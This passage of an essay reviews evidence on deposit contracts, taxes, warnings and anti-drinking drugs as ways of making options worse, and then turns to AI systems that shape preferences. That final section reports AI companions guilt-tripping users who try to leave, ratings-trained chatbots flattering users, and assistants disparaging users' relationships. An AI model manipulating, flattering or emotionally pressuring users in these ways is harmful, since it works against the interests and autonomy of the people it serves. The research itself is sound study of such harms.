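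Smoking deposits have produced more lasting change, though for fewer people. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 781 smokers a deposit account. Smokers could pay in any amount over six months. The bank returned the money if a urine test then showed that the smoker had quit, and otherwise gave it to charity. Eighty-three people (11%) signed up, and by the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they spent on cigarettes in six months.

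Giné and colleagues tested people again a year after the start, with little warning and no money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who hadn't, depending on how one counts untested people. The pass rate without the offer was 8.9% to 14.7%, so the relative increase was nearly 40%.

These estimates may be too high. An increase of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people would mean about 27 extra non-smokers, but only 21 of the 83 people who signed up passed the later test, and some of those would have quit anyway. Giné and colleagues say the offer may also have influenced people who turned it down, perhaps by making them think about quitting. If it didn't, chance probably exaggerated the effect.

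It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the money. A bank employee visited most clients every week to collect deposits, and a smoker might have quit to avoid smelling of cigarettes when the employee arrived. In the first part of the trial, only 4.3% of the people who were offered the account without these visits signed up for it.

### Savers who failed their own contracts

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) examines the people for whom a penalty fails. A Philippine bank offered some of the study's 913 low-income participants an account to save for a large expense such as school fees. Each client chose a goal, a schedule of regular deposits and a penalty for falling three deposits behind. The bank would give the penalty to charity.

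Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 (27%) accepted. People who were offered the account saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than a comparison group, which saved 27 pesos on average. But of the 114 who accepted, 51 completed their plans and 63 (55%) defaulted. Most defaulters lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and 31 lost everything they had saved in the account to the penalty.

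Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well. Illnesses and lost jobs would cause defaults throughout the savings period, but 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposits after opening the account. John thinks many underestimated how large a penalty they would need, since 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed for their goal. Nora made the same mistake when she agreed to a penalty of 0.4 and drank anyway. Clients who had little say over household spending were also more likely to default, so some may have found that their families wouldn't let them set the money aside.

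People who seemed most aware of their self-control problems tended to avoid the account. John identified them as those whose choices showed present bias and who also said they felt strongly tempted to spend. Those in this group who did sign up chose larger penalties. Like the gym results, this suggests that weak penalties appeal most to people who only partly understand their problem.

Later, the bank invited clients to sign up for the contract again, and their responses are the study's closest measure of what they thought of it. The offer was declined by 71% of those who had defaulted and 35% of those who had succeeded. Some successful savers may have had nothing more to save for. But every client had freely chosen the account and set the penalty, and more than half did not want to repeat it. Many of these contracts would fail the test set by a version of the endorsement view that requires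 approval both before and after. The results fit better with a view based on what actually happens to people.

The rickshaw drivers judged their scheme more favourably. At the end of the study, Schilbach offered every driver a choice between sobriety payments and flat payments. Among men who had received flat payments throughout, 31% chose the sobriety payments over 150 rupees. Men who had received sobriety payments throughout were, by an imprecise estimate, 14 percentage points more likely to make that choice. Their willingness to pay to continue the sobriety payments is some evidence that they thought the scheme had helped them, since they had already experienced its drawbacks.

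### Who bears the loss

A person who keeps choosing the worsened option gets the penalty without the benefit. In the smoking study, 54 of the 83 people who signed up failed the six-month test. According to John, they lost an average of 277 pesos (about $5.50) each, or roughly $300 in total.

If half of the 21 people who later passed would have quit anyway, the lost deposits come to about $28 for each person who stopped smoking because of the contract. That is very cheap, but the people who lost the money weren't the people who stopped. Judged by its effect on each person, the contract was bad for most of those who signed, unless trying to quit helped them in other ways. Several told the researchers that they had cut down.

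The contract looks better to someone deciding whether to sign. On the same assumption, each smoker had about a 65% chance of losing $5.50 and a 13% chance of quitting because of the contract. Most smokers would probably think that a good bet, partly because the stakes were small and people who were doing badly could stop making deposits. A fixed penalty of $500 would be a much worse bet unless it made failure far less likely.

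John's savers fare worse by this reasoning. The defaulters lost 11,370 pesos in total, so each of the 51 successful clients would have had to gain at least 223 pesos from the account to compensate them. They may well have gained that much, but they didn't have to compensate anyone, and the penalties went to charity. In one of Halpern's programmes, people who quit smoking received the deposits of group members who didn't, so they profited directly from the others' failure.

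Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average person who signed a gym contract was worse off by $7.91, $18.69 or $10.51, depending on the target. Some lost the $80, and others put off going and crammed their visits in near the deadline. Paying everybody for each visit would produce the same average increase in exercise with a larger gain for society. The calculation depends on a model of how much exercise is worth to people, and the average includes members who benefited. But it favours improving one option over worsening the other where that is possible, because someone who goes only three times gets three payments instead of a penalty.

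### Taxes on smokers

People can't decline a tax the way they can decline a deposit contract. A tax of $1 on a pack of 20 costs someone who smokes 15 cigarettes a day about $274 a year if she doesn't cut down, nearly twice the one-time deposit that 86% of Halpern's smokers refused.

If a smoker already smokes exactly as much as is best for her, raising the price of cigarettes can only harm her. To examine whether taxes leave smokers better off, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan matched cigarette taxes to surveys in which people in the United States and Canada rated their own happiness (*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, 2005). Because a tax can change who smokes, they looked at everyone whose characteristics made them likely to smoke, whether or not they did. In both countries, higher taxes went with greater happiness among these people.

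If the taxes caused the difference, this is the best evidence here that making an option worse can benefit people who never asked for the change. It supports the welfare case for doing so and suggests that many smokers don't choose what is best for them. But governments may raise taxes while also restricting smoking in other ways, which makes the cause harder to identify. The result is also an average, so people who quit or never started because of the tax could have gained a lot while those who kept smoking and paid it lost.

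The people who keep paying the tax probably include many of the most addicted smokers, and some who like smoking and don't want to stop. The endorsement view can't justify the tax to those who don't want to stop, though it might justify it to someone who wants cigarettes to be too expensive for her. If the standard is existing desires, a smoker who wants her money and her cigarettes more than she wants to quit loses from the tax, even if she would later be glad of it. A government could reduce these losses by spending the revenue on help for smokers, including rewards for quitting. The policy would then improve the option of quitting as well as making smoking worse.

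### Warnings that hurt

Warnings can also make an option worse by making it less enjoyable. In the Philippine smoking study, Giné and colleagues gave some smokers a wallet-sized picture of a blackened lung, rotten teeth, a premature baby or a child on a respirator, to keep where they usually smoked. More than 99% accepted a card, but the cards had no significant effect on quitting. A year later, only about 5% of those interviewed were using them to resist cravings. People who willingly accept an unpleasant reminder may find it just as easy to avoid looking at it.

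A warning that people can't put away may be more unpleasant for them. Linda Thunström's *Good for Some, Bad for Others* (2019) found that calorie labels tended to make people with weak self-control over food feel worse, while people with strong self-control could find them pleasant. If so, the labels are unpleasant mainly for the people they are supposed to help.

A label may make someone enjoy her burger less without changing what she orders, just as a drug that makes wine taste only slightly off may not stop her from drinking it. Someone who always orders the salad loses nothing and may enjoy feeling virtuous. A researcher who counted only what people ordered would find no effect and might conclude that the label was harmless.

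The calorie label doesn't deceive the burger eater or bypass her reasoning, and she may want to know what she is eating. But a restaurant can give her that information without making her feel guilty. It could print the calorie count plainly, or in red beside a picture of a bulging waistline, and she would learn the same thing about the burger from either menu. If she orders the same lunch from the second menu but enjoys it less as a result, the restaurant has harmed her without informing her any better.

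## Whether aversive drugs change what people want

Deposits and taxes make an option more expensive but mostly leave people's tastes unchanged. A drug that makes Nora ill if she drinks might change her taste for wine, or it might only make her afraid of the wine she still wants. She could stay sober for a year in either case, so counting her sober days would not distinguish the two. If she is only afraid, she has spent the year wanting something she can no longer enjoy.

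### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it has on someone, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. They usually go together, but they depend on partly different systems in the brain. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, will starve beside a bowl of food, but they still lick their lips like other rats when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson argue that addiction strengthens wanting but not liking, so an addict may crave a drink she barely enjoys.

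Wanting in this sense is a craving, not a considered desire like Nora's wish to be sober. A drug could reduce her craving for wine, reduce her pleasure in drinking it, or change neither and cause an unpleasant effect afterwards. Only the first would directly relieve her longing.

### Disulfiram

The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then an enzyme called aldehyde dehydrogenase quickly turns that into something harmless. Disulfiram blocks this enzyme. If someone drinks while taking it, acetaldehyde builds up, and she soon becomes flushed and sick, with a racing heart. According to the review *Disulfiram*, an American doctor noticed in 1937 that workers in a rubber plant, an industry that used disulfiram, felt ill after drinking. In the 1940s two Danish researchers, who hoped the drug would cure intestinal worms, tested it on themselves and found that drinking made them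 ill too.

Soyka and Rösner (2021), in *Pharmacotherapy of alcohol withdrawal*, explain that disulfiram doesn't alter the biochemical effects of alcohol. They think it works mainly because patients expect a bad reaction if they drink. If so, disulfiram is like Nora's £50 forfeit, except that the penalty is physical and comes within minutes.

### Testing a threat

The largest trial of disulfiram was discouraging. *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (Anton, 1995) describes the trial, published in 1986, in which Fuller and colleagues followed 605 men at nine Veterans Administration medical centres for a year. They gave one group the usual 250 mg a day and another 1 mg, too little to cause a reaction. Both groups knew they were taking disulfiram but not how much. The remaining men knew they were taking none. About 19% of the men on the full dose stayed completely abstinent, and the rate was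 about the same among the others.

Anton adds that men given disulfiram drank on fewer days. Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues (2014) write in *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* that this was true only of a cooperative subset. Just 20% of the 577 men who completed the trial had taken their tablets as instructed.

Skinner and colleagues combined 22 randomised trials of 2,414 patients in total. They measured disulfiram's advantage in standard deviations, where about 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Patients know which treatment they are getting in *open* trials but not in *blinded* ones.

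| Trials | Advantage of disulfiram | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |
| Open | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| Open, with supervised tablets | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Open, without supervision | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |

In a blinded trial, patients in both groups have reason to avoid alcohol, because any of them might be taking disulfiram and become ill if they drink. Comparing the groups is therefore a reasonable test of whether disulfiram's chemical action reduces the desire to drink, and these trials give little sign that it does. However, a small effect would fit within the confidence interval, and many patients may not have taken the tablets.

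We would also expect a result near zero if disulfiram did nothing. To find out whether the threat works, researchers have to compare people who face it with people who don't. The open trials make this comparison, and on average they favour disulfiram. But the Veterans Administration trial made it too, and neither group that believed it was taking disulfiram did better than the group that took none. Skinner and colleagues attribute this to patients not taking their tablets. That is plausible, because a man who has stopped taking disulfiram has no reaction to fear if he drinks, and it fits the better results under supervision.

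The size of the effect is less certain. Patients and staff who know which treatment is being given may try harder or report more success. None of the 22 trials met more than four of six standard quality criteria, and six trials met none. Five of the supervised trials share a first author, De Sousa, and report success rates of 79% to 90% with disulfiram and 42% to 56% with other drugs. Extra attention doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, since disulfiram did better in eight of the ten trials that supervised both groups equally. But *Medications for the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, a 2023 review, cites a research agency that considered the evidence insufficient. The threat probably works for people who take the tablets, but perhaps less well than the averages suggest.

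### Craving without drinking

In *Effectiveness of Disulfiram as Adjunct to Addiction‐Focused Treatment*, Schallenberg, Vogel‐Blaschka and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 45 patients with severe alcohol problems at a clinic in Dresden. The patients had been in hospital an average of about 21 times. Staff typically watched them take disulfiram three times a week, and most also had psychotherapy. Half the patients stayed abstinent for at least a year.

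Twenty of the 45 patients reported some craving during treatment. They stayed abstinent about as long as those who reported none, so disulfiram may have helped people resist cravings without removing them. The evidence is weak because the study had no comparison group, the staff didn't measure craving systematically, and a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 45.

Disulfiram might weaken the desire to drink indirectly, by giving people practice in not drinking, an idea that Skinner and colleagues cite. If Nora walks past the pub every Friday for a year without going in, she may come to want to go in less. She is less likely to learn to find wine disgusting, because she would have to drink it and be sick, which most patients seem to avoid. Only 13 of the Dresden patients had a recorded reaction to alcohol, although 37 drank at some point during treatment.

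### Taking the tablet

Many of those 37 presumably avoided the reaction by stopping the tablets first. Stopping disulfiram on their own initiative was the most common way people returned to drinking, accounting for 44% of cases. *Comorbidity of Alcoholism and Psychiatric Disorders* points out that the reaction is strong enough to make most people stop drinking while they take the drug, but that some stop taking the drug instead.

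Stopping the tablets doesn't make drinking safe right away, because the body has to make new enzyme. A drink can cause a reaction for up to two weeks after the last tablet. This delay helps someone with present bias. To drink safely on Friday night, Nora would have to stop the tablets days earlier, when she still prefers to be sober.

Supervision makes it even harder for patients to skip the drug. Brewer and Streel (2025), in *Disulfiram Treatment for Alcohol Abuse*, have considered it crucial since the early 1980s, but they have also studied how patients evade it. Some of the early successes they mention were with repeat offenders, whose consent raises the doubts already discussed about drugs for offenders. Nora's husband may be helping her keep a promise when he watches her swallow each tablet, but she may have made that promise because of him.

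Patients on disulfiram had side effects at 1.4 times the rate of comparison patients, although few in either group needed hospital treatment. These trials excluded many people for whom the drug would be dangerous. In severe cases, drinking on disulfiram can disturb the heart's rhythm or cause loss of consciousness, and a few people have died. The Dresden clinic therefore checked patients for heart and liver disease first. The threat does little harm if Nora never drinks, but if she does, the penalty may be far greater than any she would have chosen for herself.

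### Making alcohol less rewarding

Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, through which alcohol produces some of its pleasure, but doesn't make people ill when they drink. In Berridge's terms, it acts mainly on liking, though it may reduce wanting too. Its average effect is modest. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people given a long-acting injection of naltrexone had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than people on placebo.

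In Skinner and colleagues' open trials, disulfiram beat naltrexone by 0.77 standard deviations. But most of these trials measured abstinence or relapse, which favours a drug that makes people ill from the first drink over one that makes drinking less enjoyable. Someone who cuts down from seven glasses to two on naltrexone counts as a failure if the goal is abstinence.

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Some people who took it to lose weight found they were drinking less. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested low doses on 48 people who weren't seeking treatment. In the laboratory, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink and paid them to put off starting for up to 50 minutes. Participants then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those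 on semaglutide drank less than those on placebo, but they were no more likely to abstain and didn't delay drinking for longer. The estimate of how much participants drank comes from only 25 people.

The pattern at home was similar. People on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on just as many days. The drug may make a second or third drink less appealing without removing the desire to drink, since removing that desire should also reduce the number of drinking days.

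Klausen and colleagues ran a larger trial in Copenhagen with 108 patients who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. All could have up to ten sessions of therapy, and half also received a higher dose of semaglutide weekly for 26 weeks. At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. By the end, this had fallen to about 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with placebo. On a 30-point scale, craving fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

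The comparison may not have been fully blind. Patients on semaglutide lost 11 kg on average, compared with 2 kg on placebo, so many could have guessed their group, and five people left the placebo group after getting a semaglutide prescription. A blood marker of drinking fell with semaglutide and stayed level with placebo, which supports the result. But the placebo group reported drinking far less than before, even though their marker didn't fall. They may have exaggerated, or they may have cut down before the first blood test.

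Semaglutide may also be slightly aversive. Of the 54 patients who took it, 31 had nausea, compared with 4 on placebo, and 13 developed an aversion to some foods, compared with 1 on placebo. Klausen and colleagues doubt that nausea explains the reduction in drinking, because the nausea usually passes.

CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) describes fewer heavy drinking days and less daily craving in a smaller, eight-week trial of semaglutide tablets with 50 adults. But the trial missed its main target, and participants drank as often as before, according to Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026).

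The most direct evidence about wanting comes from a related drug, exenatide. The review *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* cites a trial in which brain scans showed that exenatide weakened the response of reward-related areas to reminders of alcohol. The drug did not reduce heavy drinking overall in that trial, but it seemed to help patients with obesity. In rodents, according to *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health*, activating GLP-1 receptors reduces the burst of dopamine that alcohol causes without lowering the usual dopamine level. Together with the craving scores, these findings make it likely that semaglutide reduces wanting. It is much less clear whether people also enjoy their drinks less, because a craving score doesn't measure enjoyment.

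### Do other pleasures fade?

A drug that acts on reward might affect more than drinking. Bennett (2026), in *'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing*, reports that some users feel flat or joyless. The Indian Express' *Ozempic personality* describes one user who had stopped seeking out things that used to excite him. Doctors in the same article say that this doesn't seem common and that nobody knows whether the drugs cause it. Eating less, feeling tired and missing shared meals could all make life duller.

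*Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* (2026) describes anhedonia-like symptoms (a loss of pleasure or interest) in three patients on tirzepatide, a drug that acts partly like semaglutide. The Russian news report *Popular weight-loss drugs may deprive patients of interest in life*, by Marshak, apparently covers the same cases. Marshak writes that pleasure faded at the highest doses and soon returned when doctors reduced them. The timing suggests that the drug was responsible, but three cases can't show how often this happens, and patients may feel better on a lower dose because they expect to.

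Larger studies, however, suggest that a general loss of pleasure is unlikely to be common. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor activation and mental health* cites randomised trials in which these drugs moderately reduced depressive symptoms in people with obesity or diabetes. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores. In the Copenhagen trial, psychological health improved slightly more with semaglutide than with placebo, though overall quality of life did not. But these results are averages, which could hide a few people who lose interest in many things, and someone can enjoy music less without becoming depressed.

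A drug could make someone drink less by dulling all their pleasures, so a fall in drinking doesn't show that the drug has left other pleasures intact. In the present-bias example, Nora drinks because, on the night, drinking scores 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 and a sober evening scores 5. Suppose a drug took a quarter off all her pleasures but left the hangover as bad as before. Drinking would then score 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and a sober evening 3.75, so she would stay sober, but her evening would be worth only 3.75. A drug that took a quarter off the pleasure of drinking alone would also keep her sober, and her evening would still be worth 5.

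### What is left after stopping

If Nora learned to find wine disgusting through repeated nausea, the disgust would be hard to undo. It would probably fade if she drank several times without feeling sick, but she would avoid wine and never learn that it no longer made her sick. Stopping the drugs is easier than undoing the disgust, but it doesn't always return her to how she was before she took them.

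| | What it mainly lowers | Can she stop? | What probably remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disulfiram | How good she expects drinking to be, by adding the threat of illness | Yes, but drinking may be unsafe for two weeks | Her old desire, unless it has faded with practice |
| Naltrexone | The pleasure of drinking | Yes, within days for tablets or about a month for an injection | Her old pleasure, perhaps with a weaker craving |
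| Semaglutide | Craving and the amount she drinks at a time | Yes, over several weeks | Uncertain for alcohol |
| Conditioned disgust | Both wanting and liking | Not at will | The disgust, until she unlearns it |

Some doctors ask patients to take naltrexone before drinking, on the theory that repeated drinks with little pleasure will weaken the craving. People who stop semaglutide usually regain much of the weight they lost, so their interest in alcohol might return with their appetite. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody collected data on drinking after the Copenhagen trial ended. Disulfiram can be harder to stop if a doctor implants it under the skin, which removes the daily choice of whether to take it.

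### Whether the drug serves her own values

Which drug suits Nora depends on whether she objects only to drinking or also to her longing to drink. Disulfiram may not remove the longing, so if she hates that feeling, semaglutide would be a better choice, provided it works for her. If she would like to be able to drink two glasses at a wedding and stop, disulfiram would prevent that.

Some people clearly want the threat. Skinner and colleagues mention a trial that 158 patients refused to join, 63 of them because they wanted disulfiram and might not have been given it. Taking the drug as tablets also gives people repeated chances to change their minds. A patient who stops may have reconsidered the treatment, or may just want a drink that weekend. Of the Dresden patients who drank, about a quarter dropped out after their first lapse, but the rest stayed in the programme for another 22 months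 on average. Their decision to return after drinking is better evidence that they endorsed the treatment than their consent at the start.

A patient's approval of her treatment is easier to interpret with disulfiram than with semaglutide. Disulfiram seems to leave the desire for alcohol unchanged, so a patient who is glad to be sober isn't glad merely because the drug has stopped her wanting to drink. If semaglutide dulls a patient's interest in wine and also in the parties where she drank it, she may not miss the parties, and she may tell her doctor that she has lost nothing she cares about.

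Stopping the drug for a while, as in Elster's test, would show her whether her interest in parties returned and whether she still wanted to give up that interest to be sober. In Copenhagen, a doctor phoned participants five weeks after the trial to check on their safety. Most of the semaglutide would have left their bodies by then, so such a call would be a good time to ask whether they wanted to go back on it.

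## Recommender systems and AI assistants that shape preferences

A doctor who prescribes disulfiram knows that it makes drinking worse for the patient. The developers of a recommender system, which picks each user's next video or post, usually can't tell whether the system makes one option better for the user or another one worse. They train it on people's choices, which can be the same in both cases.

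### What choices leave out

Suppose Nora has an app that sends her suggestions for the evening, and its developers reward the software every time she stays sober. Economists and programmers often predict choices with a *logit model*, in which the better option is more likely but never certain. If a sober evening is worth *a* to Nora and an evening of drinking is worth *b*, the probability that she stays sober is

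1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters. When *a* is 5 and *b* is 8, Nora stays sober on 5% of evenings. Raising *a* by 4 increases this to 73%, and so does lowering *b* by 4.

| | Sober evening | Drinking | Chance she stays sober | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 8 | 5% | 7.9 |
| Raising by 4 | 9 | 8 | 73% | 8.7 |
| Lowering by 4 | 5 | 4 | 73% | 4.7 |

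Nora's expected welfare is the average of the two values, weighted by how often she chooses each. After raising, for example, it is 0.73 × 9 + 0.27 × 8 = 8.7. The software gets the same reward whether her evenings are worth 8.7 or 4.7. If it takes fewer messages to spoil her wine than to find her a choir she enjoys, training will favour spoiling the wine.

As in the earlier example of the three mustards, a third option can distinguish raising from lowering if it stays as good as before. Suppose Nora could also go to her sister's, which is worth 6. If the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to its value, she goes there on 11% of evenings at first, 4% after raising and 67% after lowering. But if the app also lowered evenings at her sister's by 4, the three options would be worth 5, 4 and 2, compared with 9, 8 and 6 after raising. The differences between the options are the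 same in both cases, so she would choose each one equally often. An app that makes everything else in a person's life worse can therefore look, in data on people's choices, like an app that has improved.

Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can work out both what a person prefers and how rational she is from her behavior alone, without making normative assumptions. If Nora drinks on 95% of evenings, her choices don't show whether drinking is worth 8 to her, or only 3 and she can't resist it.

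### Software that can change its user

Developers often train an AI system to get the highest total score from a single *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues examine what goes wrong when the system can change how its user would score things. In their framework, called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the user is in some cognitive state at each step, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and any action the system takes can change both the world and the user's state.

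In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a believer who would score each further one at 100. If the software maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment, converting him gives a better total by the third step, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. The original Bob would want the software never to do this, while the converted Bob would want it always to, so no policy is best by both standards.

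Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could choose and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Locks in her first preferences |
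| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the software | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided the software doesn't alter how she develops | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring all later steps | Weaker software that can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to pick the state |
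| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach | A single objection blocks a change |

A recommender that maximises clicks is roughly maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers is closer to maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them.

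Software that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. Software that maximises the original Derek's scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he would then score every step at −10.

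ParetoUD, the most cautious objective, allows the software to act only if every version of the user that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as leaving her alone. With her original desires, Nora rates drinking at 8 and a sober evening at 5, so the software couldn't make her sober, whether by raising or by lowering, even if she had asked for the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't directly express preferences about moving from one set of preferences to another.

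Limiting how far ahead the software plans is only a partial solution. Suppose the software could make Nora love sober evenings by sending annoying messages that leave her 30 points worse off, after which she would gain 1 point an evening. It would leave her alone if it planned 20 evenings ahead, but change her if it planned 40 ahead. A short horizon can also lead software to show clickbait, because it counts today's click and ignores the user's later loss of trust.

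In principle, the framework can distinguish raising from lowering. An evening's real-time reward is 9 after raising, 8 with no change and 5 after lowering, so the software would raise and never lower. But this comparison requires scores on the same scale before and after the change. Developers can't get those from Nora's choices alone, because she would make the same choices whether her scores were 5 and 4 or 9 and 8.

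These examples are all invented. They prove that each objective can go wrong, but they are no evidence of how often real systems do.

Later research has mostly broadened the problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers should govern how a person's preferences develop, not just satisfy the ones she has. They want her preferences to stay coherent, well grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation, and to develop in ways that empower her. These conditions can conflict. For example, Nora might fully endorse a disgust that misrepresents how wine tastes.

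*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies a similar criticism to personalised assistants, which target a user's current preferences and so don't allow for changes in the user or her society. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that many systems rely on a single measurement of people's moral preferences. A developer needs repeated measurements to find out whether someone has changed her mind or just answers inconsistently.

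### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that knowing what caused a change in someone's taste isn't enough to show whether she welcomes it. Some people are glad that a recommender changed what they like. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, and a system that served him only what he already enjoys would leave him disliking them.

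They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film classification warns viewers what a film contains. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who had watched several 1970s musicals could then confirm that she likes them or tell the system to ignore them.

Ashton and Franklin accept that this would not end manipulation, because a system could first change people's higher-order preferences, as Zinke's machine does. They leave open how easy that would be in practice. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak higher-order preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so a system would also need to know how much each matters to the person.

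As with treatment at a clinic, consent would have to cover the method as well as the result. The developers of Nora's app would therefore need to ask her for separate consent to teach her to enjoy sober evenings and to put her off wine.

Even careful questions may not uncover a settled preference. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people often form preferences about their feed while answering questions about it, and sometimes answer without having a strong view. It recommends letting people mark answers as tentative and change them later.

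An assistant could help people form preferences, but current ones seem to be bad at it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who didn't yet know everything they wanted. These customers were easier to help than real ones, since they could form a preference after a single action by the assistant and never forgot it. Leading models still failed to help them develop their preferences.

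When an assistant asks for consent may matter too. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of no more than ten minutes with a language model shifted people's reported values toward a personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale. The shift had receded by the next task. Even a temporary shift could affect someone's answer if the assistant asked at the end of a conversation, so asking the next day would be safer.

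### Making it unpleasant to leave

The clearest cases of lowering in software are designs that make leaving unpleasant. The economist Richard Thaler calls techniques that serve the designer at the user's expense *sludge*, and a common one is to make a task slow or needlessly complicated. Some companies let people delete an account only from a desktop computer, or label the button for declining an offer something like "No, I like paying full price".

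De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a more personal version of this in apps that offer artificial friends and partners. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something by leaving. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

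De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, four of which are in the table.

| Reply | Further messages from the user | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
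| Claiming to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

The hint is closer to making staying more attractive, because it offers a reason to stay, even if that reason is empty. The other two manipulative replies make leaving feel worse. They kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did, but not as long as the hint. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, but enjoyment didn't.

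De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of these, the user said again that they were leaving. So the replies delayed people but mostly didn't make them prefer to stay. The delays were short, and the participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment can't show how much time regular users lose to such replies.

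A further experiment found that these tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid them. Companies have less reason to avoid making a user's other options worse, since that would make her more likely to stay.

### Companions and the people they compete with

An assistant could make a user's friends or partner less appealing by criticising them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. In some conversations, the assistant called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it.

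Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, because they couldn't see what happened afterwards. Severe potential was rare, and even the most common kind, a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. A harsh description may also be true, and a warning about an abusive partner is useful information. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which is worrying for anyone who trains assistants on ratings.

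Experiments provide better evidence of causation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a *sycophantic* assistant, one that readily takes the user's side, were less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

The closest test of making an option worse is a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world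 social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot.

The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did. The comparison also has the same ambiguity as Nora's choices. The group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

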